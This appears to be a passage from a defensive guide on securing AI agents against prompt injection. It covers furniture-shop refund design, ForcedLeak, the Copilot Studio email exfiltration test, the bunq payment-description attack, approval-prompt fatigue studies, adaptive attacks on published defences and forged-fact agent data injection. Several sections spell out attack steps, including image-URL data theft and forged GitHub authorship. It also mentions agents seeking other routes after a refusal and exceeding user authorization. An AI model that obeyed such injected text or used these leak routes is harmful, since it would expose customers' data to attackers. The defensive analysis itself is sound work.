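| Order lookup | Customer number 1041 | A button for each of Nadia's recent orders |
| Refund code | The order Nadia clicked, her customer number and the return rules | A refund of $640, a choice of collection dates and a "Confirm" button |
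| Return system | Nadia's confirmation and chosen date | A return number |
| Reply model | "Return accepted", "sofa", "$640", "Thursday" and the return number | A polite reply |

Only the request matcher reads Nadia's message, and it can only output the name of an approved request. Her message therefore can't make the reply model promise $689. The reply model also can't follow an injection that Nadia has pasted by accident, such as an instruction to hide her order details in a link.

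The reply model can't respond to anything else in Nadia's message either. If a manager did promise to refund the delivery charge, she gets no answer about it. The reply should come with a button that sends her original message to an employee, who can check with the manager.

For a return, a fixed template would do almost as well as the reply model and could not get the amount wrong. A model is more useful when the result is long, such as when the bot has to summarize several pages of assembly instructions.

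### Settling access in the login session

In Nadia's case, the customer number comes from the login session and no model can change it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest two ways to protect other customers' orders. The bot can ask for the customer's credentials before it takes an action, or software can block the model from reaching anyone else's data for the whole session. The second is more convenient, and it prevents the model from reading other people's orders as well as changing them.

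The refund rules belong in the same code. A function for starting a return might look like this:

```
start_return(session, order_id):
    order = find_order(order_id, owner=session.customer_id)
    if order is missing: refuse
    if order arrived more than 30 days ago: refuse
    refund = order.item_price - order.already_refunded
    if refund > 1000: send to an employee
    otherwise: ask the customer to confirm
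```

The model may supply an order number, but not a customer number or an amount. If a hijacked model supplies somebody else's order number, the function finds nothing. The code should repeat these checks when the customer confirms, because another refund might have gone through in the meantime. It should also limit the total refunded to each account in a month, since a limit on single refunds does little against someone who makes 50 requests.

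An instruction in the system prompt to discuss only the current customer's orders would be much weaker, because the model would still make the decision. In December 2025, the security company Tenable demonstrated a similar weakness with a travel agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A prompt injection made the agent use its tool for updating items to change a price from $1,000 to $0. A booking tool may need to change dates or the number of guests, but it should not be able to change prices.

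The furniture bot only does things that customers can already do on the website, so it can call the same functions with the same checks. Someone who hijacks it then gains no more power over orders than they already had. Customers can still lie to the bot about a damaged sofa, as they can on the website's return form.

Relying on the login session is inconvenient for people who bought as guests or have forgotten their passwords. The bot can send them a login link, but only to the email address already on the order, because an address typed into the chat or shown as the sender of an email doesn't prove who someone is.

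Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, earned over $50,000 in bug bounties from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how he targeted a feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. He forged a sender's address so that a chatbot would treat his request as a genuine customer's, then used an instruction in the chat to make it send what was effectively a phishing email from the company's own support address. Sending transcripts only to the address on the logged-in account would have stopped him from emailing anyone else.

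### Adding free conversation

A shop doesn't have to restrict the whole bot to approved requests. It can send questions about narrow staircases or missing screws to a separate model that reads only public documents and has no access to customer records. This model can talk freely with customers, because an injection can't make it reveal an order or issue a refund.

If the customer decides during the conversation to return something, the model can display the return button. The button starts the same fixed steps that Nadia followed, and those steps receive nothing from the conversation. The model can therefore suggest a workflow without controlling what happens in it.

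The shop still risks embarrassment on the free side. A topic classifier is useful there because a wrong decision leads only to a bad reply. Prices should come from the catalogue, and software should remove any link that doesn't lead to the shop's own pages, since it could leak private details a customer has typed into the chat.

In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring confirmation before ten standard actions in Agentforce, its platform for building sales and customer-service agents, according to its *Security Advisories*. These actions include cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details. Salesforce recommends the same for sensitive actions that its clients build themselves. The advisories don't report how many people abandon a request because of the extra step.

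Having the bot ask for confirmation protects honest customers who have pasted a malicious prompt. But a dishonest customer will confirm a refund that the shop does not owe, so the limits in the refund code are still necessary.

### Strangers' text in a customer's own records

The login session determines which records the bot may open, but those records can contain text from other people, such as a gift message or a payment reference. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, by Vissers and Van hamme (2026), describes an attack that used such text. Both work for Blue41, a security company that tested the digital bank bunq's assistant.

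The testers sent an account holder €0.02 with a prompt injection in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked the assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description. The injection could then make it show the account holder a personalized phishing message inside the bank's app. Checking the login session would not have prevented this, because the account holder was entitled to see the transfer.

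Ordinary code could display the list of transactions without a model reading the descriptions. The assistant could still add up spending by date or amount. If a user asked what they had paid the dentist, a quarantined model could read each description separately and answer only yes or no. A malicious description could then cause a transfer to be wrongly counted as a dentist's bill, but it could not add any text to the reply.

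### ForcedLeak

An attacker can steal more when the agent that reads their text also has access to all of a company's customer records. Companies that use Salesforce can put a Web-to-Lead form on their websites, where anyone can leave contact details and a message. Salesforce stores each entry as a "lead", or potential customer, and employees can later ask an Agentforce agent about it.

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed an attack on this arrangement, which it named ForcedLeak. Nytro's *ForcedLeak* (2025), a repost of Noma's own article, describes the steps:

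1. The attacker fills in the form and puts a prompt injection in the Description field. This field accepts 42,000 characters, while the fields for names, company and email address accept 80 at most.
2. An employee asks the agent to check the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email to them.
3. The agent reads the description, follows the injection and looks up the email addresses of other leads. It adds an image to its answer, with the email addresses in the image's web address.
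4. The employee's browser requests the image, which sends the email addresses to the attacker.

Willison's *ForcedLeak* describes the attack as a classic case of the three conditions for data theft, with an image used to send the data out. As in EchoLeak, the browser would load images only from a list of approved sites. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, so Noma bought it for $5. A company that keeps such a list should regularly check who owns each domain on it.

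Noma also criticized the agent for answering a general question about mixing colours, which suggested that it wasn't restricted to its job. Tighter topic limits might have made the attack harder to write, but they would still have had to allow questions about leads, which a sales agent is supposed to answer. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affected any organization using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled.

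Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing an allowlist called Trusted URLs. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The confirmations Salesforce introduced in August would not have blocked this theft, because the data left when the browser loaded an image.

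The allowlist took effect on 8 September. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service. They also have to judge which domains are safe. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* explains that this newer product removes web addresses until an administrator approves them, and uses docs.google.com as its example. An administrator who approves all of docs.google.com also approves Google Forms, which the Superhuman attack used to send data out.

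### The Copilot Studio test

ForcedLeak required an employee to ask about the malicious lead. Earlier in 2025, Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, showed that a customer-service agent could leak records without any employee taking part.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test on a simplified replica of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft had presented the original on its YouTube channel as an example of what the platform could do. The agent monitored an inbox, read each customer's request and forwarded it to the right representative, filling in missing details from the company's records. The replica had a connection to customer records in Salesforce and a file listing which employee handled each account.

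The researchers put the injections in the body of ordinary incoming emails, and the agent sent data back with its own email tool. They first got the agent to reply with the names of its data sources and tools. Another email made it send them the entire account file, which had about ten rows in the replica. A third made it look up and send back dozens of customer records from Salesforce.

Nobody stole data from McKinsey or its clients. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls this one sobering. In its marketing, Zenity says the customer-service agent it demonstrated at that year's Black Hat conference was misconfigured because it let anonymous users trigger an agent with privileged access.

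Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. Zenity's original emails no longer work. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest it relies mainly on a classifier that detects injections. If so, the agent's access to records and its ability to email strangers may be unchanged, and an attacker could try other wording.

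Zenity advises companies to specify which email addresses may trigger an agent. This is good advice for an internal assistant, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from unknown senders, so the company has to restrict what the agent can do after reading a message.

### Public forms again in 2026

In April 2026, researchers disclosed two similar attacks, one on each platform. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits Capsule Security with discovering both.

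The attack on Agentforce again began with a public lead form, but the data left by email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the agent treated text from the form as a trusted prompt. An allowlist of web addresses doesn't stop an agent from emailing the records. In the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, text entered in a SharePoint form triggered actions connected to the agent, which could send customer data to an attacker's address. The Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-21520, has a severity score of 7.5.

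Both companies have patched the flaws. Claw Times, which calls the Agentforce attack PipeLeak, reports that Capsule found no limit on how much data the agent would send. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now by default requires a person to confirm before agents take actions by email. An employee would probably notice a message to an unknown address containing other customers' details. But a company that wants its agent to answer mail overnight will be tempted to turn off the confirmation.

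### Separate agents for intake and records

In ForcedLeak, the Copilot Studio test and both April attacks, the agent that read a stranger's text could also retrieve other people's records. A company can give these two jobs to separate agents, much like the two runs for handling a public bug report.

The intake agent reads the stranger's text and passes on only a short form with the type of request, the product and any customer number. The records agent looks up the records it needs, and code, not a model, routes the result.

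| | ForcedLeak | Copilot Studio test |
|---|---|---|
| What the intake agent reads | The lead's description | The incoming email |
| What it passes on | A question from a fixed list | A type of request and a customer number |
| What the records agent may open | That lead's record and the product catalogue | That customer's record |
| Where the result goes | A draft for the employee, without images | A representative on a fixed list |
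| What an attacker can still do | Choose a misleading question | Send a request to the wrong representative, or use another customer's number |

In the Copilot Studio test, the records agent would never have written to the attacker, because its job was to forward requests to representatives. The attacker could still supply another customer's number, and the representative would then receive that customer's details with a false request. Replying to the email could send those details to the attacker, so the representative should reply only to the address on the customer's record.

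In ForcedLeak, just limiting the records tool to one lead would have prevented most of the damage. The employee had asked about a single person, so the agent didn't need to look up anyone else. The attacker would have received only what they had entered in the form and anything the sales staff had added to the record. An employee who wanted to count the week's leads would have to start a new conversation with an agent that can't read the descriptions.

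Dividing the work requires at least two model calls for each message, and somebody has to design the form and keep its lists up to date. As with bug reports, the form also leaves out details. Suppose a hotel asks for 200 desks, but only if they meet its country's fire regulations, and the form has no field for those. The sales page can show the hotel's message to an employee as plain text. If the employee pastes it into a chat with the records agent, a stranger's text is back in the same input as the company's records. It is safest for the employee to read the message and type their own question.

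## Deciding which actions a person must approve

The email assistant, the coding agent and the customer-service bot all ask a person to decide when software can't determine whether an action is safe. Alex approves a reply to Marco, a developer approves a connection to a new website, and a shop employee approves a refund above $1,000. Approval is attractive because it requires no labels or fixed plan, and the agent can still attempt almost anything its user wants. But it protects the user only if the person approving reads each request carefully.

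### When a person can judge an action

Approval works best when requests are rare, the person can see the action's full effect, and the dialog names the data and its destination. A draft email on a desktop screen needs little explanation, but someone using a voice assistant cannot hear whether an address begins with Jon or John.

A shell command is harder to judge than a draft email, because the developer sees the command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect that an attacker could easily make a harmful command look innocent. The 2026 paper analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and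 in 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. These reports can't show how often approval prompts prevented harm.

Microsoft suggests using labels to make the dialog more informative. Instead of "Allow send_email?", Alex would see that the message contains figures from Priya's email and that Marco has not received them. Ordinary software can write this warning from the labels, so an injection can't change it. Kolluri and colleagues also expect labels to help, but leave the design of such dialogs to future work.

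*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing users whether they could undo the action. It also points out that agents usually look for another route after a refusal, which is useful if the user objected only to the method. But if a developer refuses to let an agent upload a report to one public website, the agent should not try another. The refusal should cover the effect, which here is making the report public.

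### How often people approve without reading

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of proposed plans that users reject, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

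In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers on their own computers. Anthropic also used the results to justify changing its product's default. Even so, a careful developer would have to do several times better than these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

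People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), though they still approved many actions they had not asked for. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. No attacker was involved. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only those a model had flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance.

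| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved nearly half of them. Cutting the approval prompts from 18 to 10 therefore did not make people more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

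The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The reason is unclear. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, and although the group did worse than model review, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Designers should still not expect users to write a good policy just because the settings page lets them write one.

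Some developers skip approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

Experienced users may be replacing approval with a different kind of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly damaging a project, but it's less useful against data theft, which may take a single web request.

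### What fewer prompts can achieve

A sandboxed agent has to ask for approval only when it needs something outside the sandbox's limits, and Anthropic credits this for an 84% drop in its permission prompts. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, says its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures are self-reported and measure interruptions, not attacks stopped.

An 84% reduction would turn 100 approval prompts into 16. If Anthropic's testers are any guide, a developer near the end of those 100 prompts would catch about 5% of dangerous commands, compared with perhaps 17% for one who saw only 16. Even 17% is poor, so most of the added safety must come from the sandbox's limits, which apply whether or not anyone reads the prompts.

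### Measuring autonomy

Fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the agent remains secure and still finishes its work. Kolluri and colleagues therefore define autonomy as the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out without human approval while preserving security. In their experiments, they measure it in two ways:

- Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks the agent completes.
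- TCR@*k* is the percentage of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three of them with 0, 1 and 4 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@1 is 50%. With unlimited approvals, its completion rate is 75%.

The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo. The first asks before every consequential action. The other three ask only when an action would violate a label policy. These are the results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs without attacks:

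| Agent | No approvals | At most one approval | Unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Label-based defences look much better in the first column than in most earlier tests, which usually counted a blocked action as a failure for the protected agent but let the undefended agent act freely. By that method, FIDES would complete 57.1% of tasks and the undefended agent 72.3%. If both agents have to work safely without a person, the undefended agent's figure falls to 35.1%.

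Prudentia does better than FIDES because it plans around the policies. Its tool descriptions state which calls are consequential, and it tracks its own context label. Before it reveals hidden text, it must explain why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make next. If a user wants to send a holiday notice and get a summary of a newsletter, an agent can do both without approval by sending the notice first. If it reads the newsletter first, it may have to ask before sending anything.

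This planning needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. Prudentia also needed more approvals (23.8 compared with 7.8), partly because the count includes only approvals for completed tasks, and FIDES completed fewer tasks overall.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of 84 prompt injection tests on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Across four models, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests when nobody intervened. Requiring approval for its consequential actions would have led to an average of 1.0 to 3.7 requests per task. No attack diverted Prudentia, and it never needed approval. However, the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text. WASP therefore provides little evidence about tasks like debugging,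 in which the next step depends on that text.

For the AgentDojo comparison, the researchers also assume that a person would stop every attack. Anthropic's experiment suggests this is far too optimistic. The assumption overstates the ordinary agent's security the most, because that agent relies entirely on human approval to stop attacks.

### Three ways to decide when to ask

The simplest rule is to ask the user before every consequential action. This requires no judgement from the software and suits an agent that sends two emails a day. But a coding agent can produce hundreds of approval requests, and its user will probably stop reading them.

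The second trigger is a model's judgement of risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer model that checks actions such as shell commands and web requests, but not file reads or edits inside the project. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't argue that a dangerous action is safe. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

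In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what its user authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer misread what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

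Codex has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that replaces user approval at the edge of the sandbox. OpenAI says that sessions with this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that attackers can mislead this kind of judgement in coding agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

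An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs found no successful attacks in 720 attempts on Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that auto mode's reviewer is effective, because the models themselves accounted for nearly all the resistance. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

The third trigger is a label violation, such as an attempt to send private data to a new reader. Persuasive wording can't change the result, provided the labels and policies are correct. But this trigger misses mistakes that involve no untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes the wrong ones, the deletion violates no label policy because the request came from the user, though a model reviewer might catch the mistake.

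| Trigger | Interruptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action | Most | People approve without reading |
| Model's judgement of risk | Few | An attacker can mislead the model, and it can misread consent |
| Label violation | Few if the agent plans well | Misses honest mistakes and depends on correct labels |

The label check and the model reviewer work well together because they catch different problems. The reviewer should be able to stop an action that the labels permit, but should never be able to permit one that they forbid. Otherwise, an attacker who misleads the reviewer also gets past the labels.

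### Sorting actions into allowed, asked and forbidden

Microsoft suggests using the descriptions that tool makers can attach to their MCP tools as a starting point. Tools that only read from a closed system can run freely. Tools that only read but reach the open internet can run if the agent passes them nothing private. Destructive tools may always need approval. These descriptions can be wrong, and they say nothing about a particular request, so the designer still has to consider each consequential action in turn:

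1. Allow the action if it would do little harm even if an attacker had chosen it.
2. Allow it if the labels show that nothing untrusted influenced it and nobody new will receive private data, unless a mistake would be both serious and permanent.
3. Otherwise, ask a person, but only if that person can see the full effect, has the authority to approve it and will get such requests rarely.
4. Forbid everything else.

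The table applies these rules to one action from each application.

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The email assistant sends Priya's sales figures to Marco after reading Marco's email | Ask Alex | Marco's text may have caused the action, but Alex can see the figures and knows whether Marco may have them |
| The coding agent runs a project's tests in a sandbox with no network or real credentials | Allow | Hostile code could damage little except the project, which the developer can restore from a saved copy |
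| The customer-service bot opens another customer's order | Forbid | The person in the chat has no authority to approve it |

A small change can move an action to another category. If the tests need a network connection and a real password for the company's database, hostile code could do serious harm, and the developer can't see that code in the command. The developer wouldn't have enough information to decide whether to approve it, so the agent should refuse to run the tests until someone sets up a test account with invented data.

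Similarly, Anthropic designed the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "Allow".

Forbidding an action also turns away some honest people. A man who wants to return a sofa his wife ordered gets the same refusal as a thief. His wife can log in and return it herself, or he can phone the shop, where an employee can check his story with her. The employee may still approve a request based on a forged document, so the refund limits should apply to employees too.

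## Testing whether a redesign holds

After deciding which actions to allow, ask about or forbid, a designer has to check that the software enforces those decisions and that the agent is still worth using. This requires measuring five things on the same version of the agent:

- **Tasks completed without an attack.**
- **Tasks completed under attack.** An injection can stop the agent from finishing the user's task even if the attacker gains nothing else.
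- **Attacker goals reached**, such as a payment to the wrong account.
- **Cost**, in model calls, tokens and waiting time.
- **Interruptions**, meaning requests for the user's approval.

It is easy to improve one of these at the expense of another.

Ordinary code should check the tool calls and the state of the test accounts to determine whether an attacker reached a goal, because a model used as a judge can also be fooled.

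### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Developers often test a defence on a published collection of attacks, most of which are older than the defence, but a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, designed to defeat a particular defence. The original papers for most of the 12 reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

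Some of the 12 defences are against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce harmful content. The table shows results for defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
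| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text for injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 95% |

MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1%. Keeping a defence secret may not help much, since attacks made without any knowledge of MELON still succeeded against it 76% of the time.

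The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The participants collectively beat every scenario in a selected set, while an automated attacker beat 69% of them. A designer should therefore have people as well as automated attackers try to break the agent, and tell those people how its defences work.

These rates don't predict how often everyday attacks would succeed, because the researchers had plenty of computing power and their attack on the scanners used each scanner's confidence score, which an outsider usually can't see. They still consider scanners useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences isolates the model from untrusted text or limits its tool calls, so the study doesn't show how well those two approaches would resist attack.

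### An adaptive test of Progent

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for out-of-band defences, which check the agent's actions from outside the model. It compares seven designs on paper: the dual LLM, CaMeL, FIDES, Progent, Conseca, RTBAS and FORGE. Going by their developers' descriptions, most are better at blocking unwanted actions than at preventing leaks.

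The researchers tested only Progent. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, which a language model writes and can loosen while the agent works. They designed their adaptive attack to make that model permit the malicious action. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. They tested eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran each test three times.

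| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one. But the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls for each.

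This is weak evidence that Progent would withstand a skilled attacker, because it comes from one hand-written attack on one small model. The researchers suspect that the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may reflect a poor attack. They did not try an attack that uses only permitted actions, an obvious tactic against a defence that blocks all other actions. The study is not peer-reviewed, and the researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach. They acknowledge these limits.

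The study also leaves out some of the five measurements. It doesn't report a completion rate without attacks, so it is unclear how much the redesign hinders ordinary users. The researchers' test protocol includes counting approval requests, but they report no count.

Testers should try each attack on an undefended agent first, as the workspace result shows. In a task the researchers examined, the undefended model read the injection, ignored it and answered the user's question. Progent's score of zero in that suite therefore doesn't measure how well Progent blocks attacks.

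### Agent data injection

A month after the Progent study, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) described an attack that can work through permitted actions. The attacker forges a fact that the agent trusts, such as who wrote a comment or what an earlier check found, rather than giving the agent orders. The agent then carries out the user's task relying on the false fact.

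The researchers demonstrated three versions on real products:

| Products | Forged fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser | The identity of a button, in a product review | The agent tries to read more reviews and clicks "Buy Now" |
| Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI | A maintainer's authorship, in a GitHub comment | The agent runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer |
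| Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | The record of a code check, in a pull request | The agent merges malicious code it has never read |

Approval prompts gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not identify the button. The coding agents asked before running commands, but they displayed reasoning based on the forged fact, which made the commands look sensible. A developer could have discovered the third forgery by reading the pull request on GitHub, but the agent was being used to make that reading unnecessary.

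Choi and colleagues also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside any agent. The forgeries succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in structured data such as emails and GitHub comments, and 33.3% to 100% of the time in web pages.

They then added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tested an agent using GPT-5.2 with various defences.

| Defence | Type | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
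| None | Ordinary agent loop | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Model that reviews actions | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | Makes trusted fields harder to forge | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Dual LLM | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | Information-flow control | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules for tool calls | 22.2% |
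| CaMeL in strict mode | Information-flow control that also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

AgentDojo's ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same agent with no added defence. A team that tested only those might have decided that GPT-5.2 needed no further protection. Progent's 22.2% attack success rate is also far above its rate in the LaunchSafe test. The two studies used different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Progent does not stop every kind of attack.

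CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of user tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. With normal policies, CaMeL dropped the untrusted label from values that its quarantined model extracted from tool results. The researchers consider this a bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. AlignmentCheck sent 14 of the 108 attacks to a person for review but gave the right reason for only one of them.

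OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". No one has publicly reported use of the attack outside research.

### Which redesigns would stop a forgery

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a maintainer recommended in a GitHub issue. The agent plans to read the issue, find the maintainer's fix and run it. If it mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's, it can follow this plan exactly and still run the stranger's command. A dual LLM agent has the same problem, because its quarantined model can pick the wrong comment.

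The forgery works because the model has to tell the trusted facts from the stranger's text when both arrive together. Ordinary code can separate them reliably. GitHub returns each comment's author in a separate field, so code can pass only the maintainers' comments to the model, even if another comment contains a maintainer's name. The code should use the account that GitHub recorded, because anyone can put a false name in a Git commit.

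This filter also removes some useful comments. If a user posts a command that fixes the problem and a maintainer replies "this works", the agent gets the reply but not the command. The developer would then have to read the user's comment and decide whether to run the command.

Information-flow control can also stop the forgery if each field has its own label, so that the software can trust the author's name but not the comment's text. If the whole response has one label, the software has to treat the stranger's text as trusted or the real author's name as untrusted. With separate labels, FIDES would show the planning model the author's name and hide the text in a variable. If a quarantined model's output then named a maintainer as the comment's author, FIDES would still label that output untrusted. Choi and colleagues did not test FIDES, so this is an inference from its design.

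To guard against a forged record of a code check, the software that merges pull requests should consult its own log. It can refuse a merge unless the log shows that the agent fetched the exact version of the code being merged. This proves that the agent received the code but not that the agent judged it correctly, so a person should still review changes from strangers.

Random identifiers make it hard to imitate a particular button on a web page. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, uses them, and the click attack failed against it. Ordinary code that reads the real button should also produce the approval prompt, so that the user sees "Buy Now" and the price.

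Random tags on field names were less effective in the AgentDojo tests. They did not stop attacks that added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment that the agent included in a total. Code that adds up the bank's own records would ignore the false entry.

Several of the earlier redesigns avoid the problem because no model has to work out the important value. The furniture shop takes Nadia's customer number from her login session, and the email assistant replies to the address the mail server authenticated. A sandbox can't prevent a forgery, but it limits what the attacker's command can reach.

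### What low attack rates allow a designer to relax

Most recent figures for attacks on models come from Anthropic. Its July 2026 comparison used a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5.

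Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but it had help from safeguards that scan what the model reads and review risky actions. In Anthropic's browser tests of the older Opus 4.5, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

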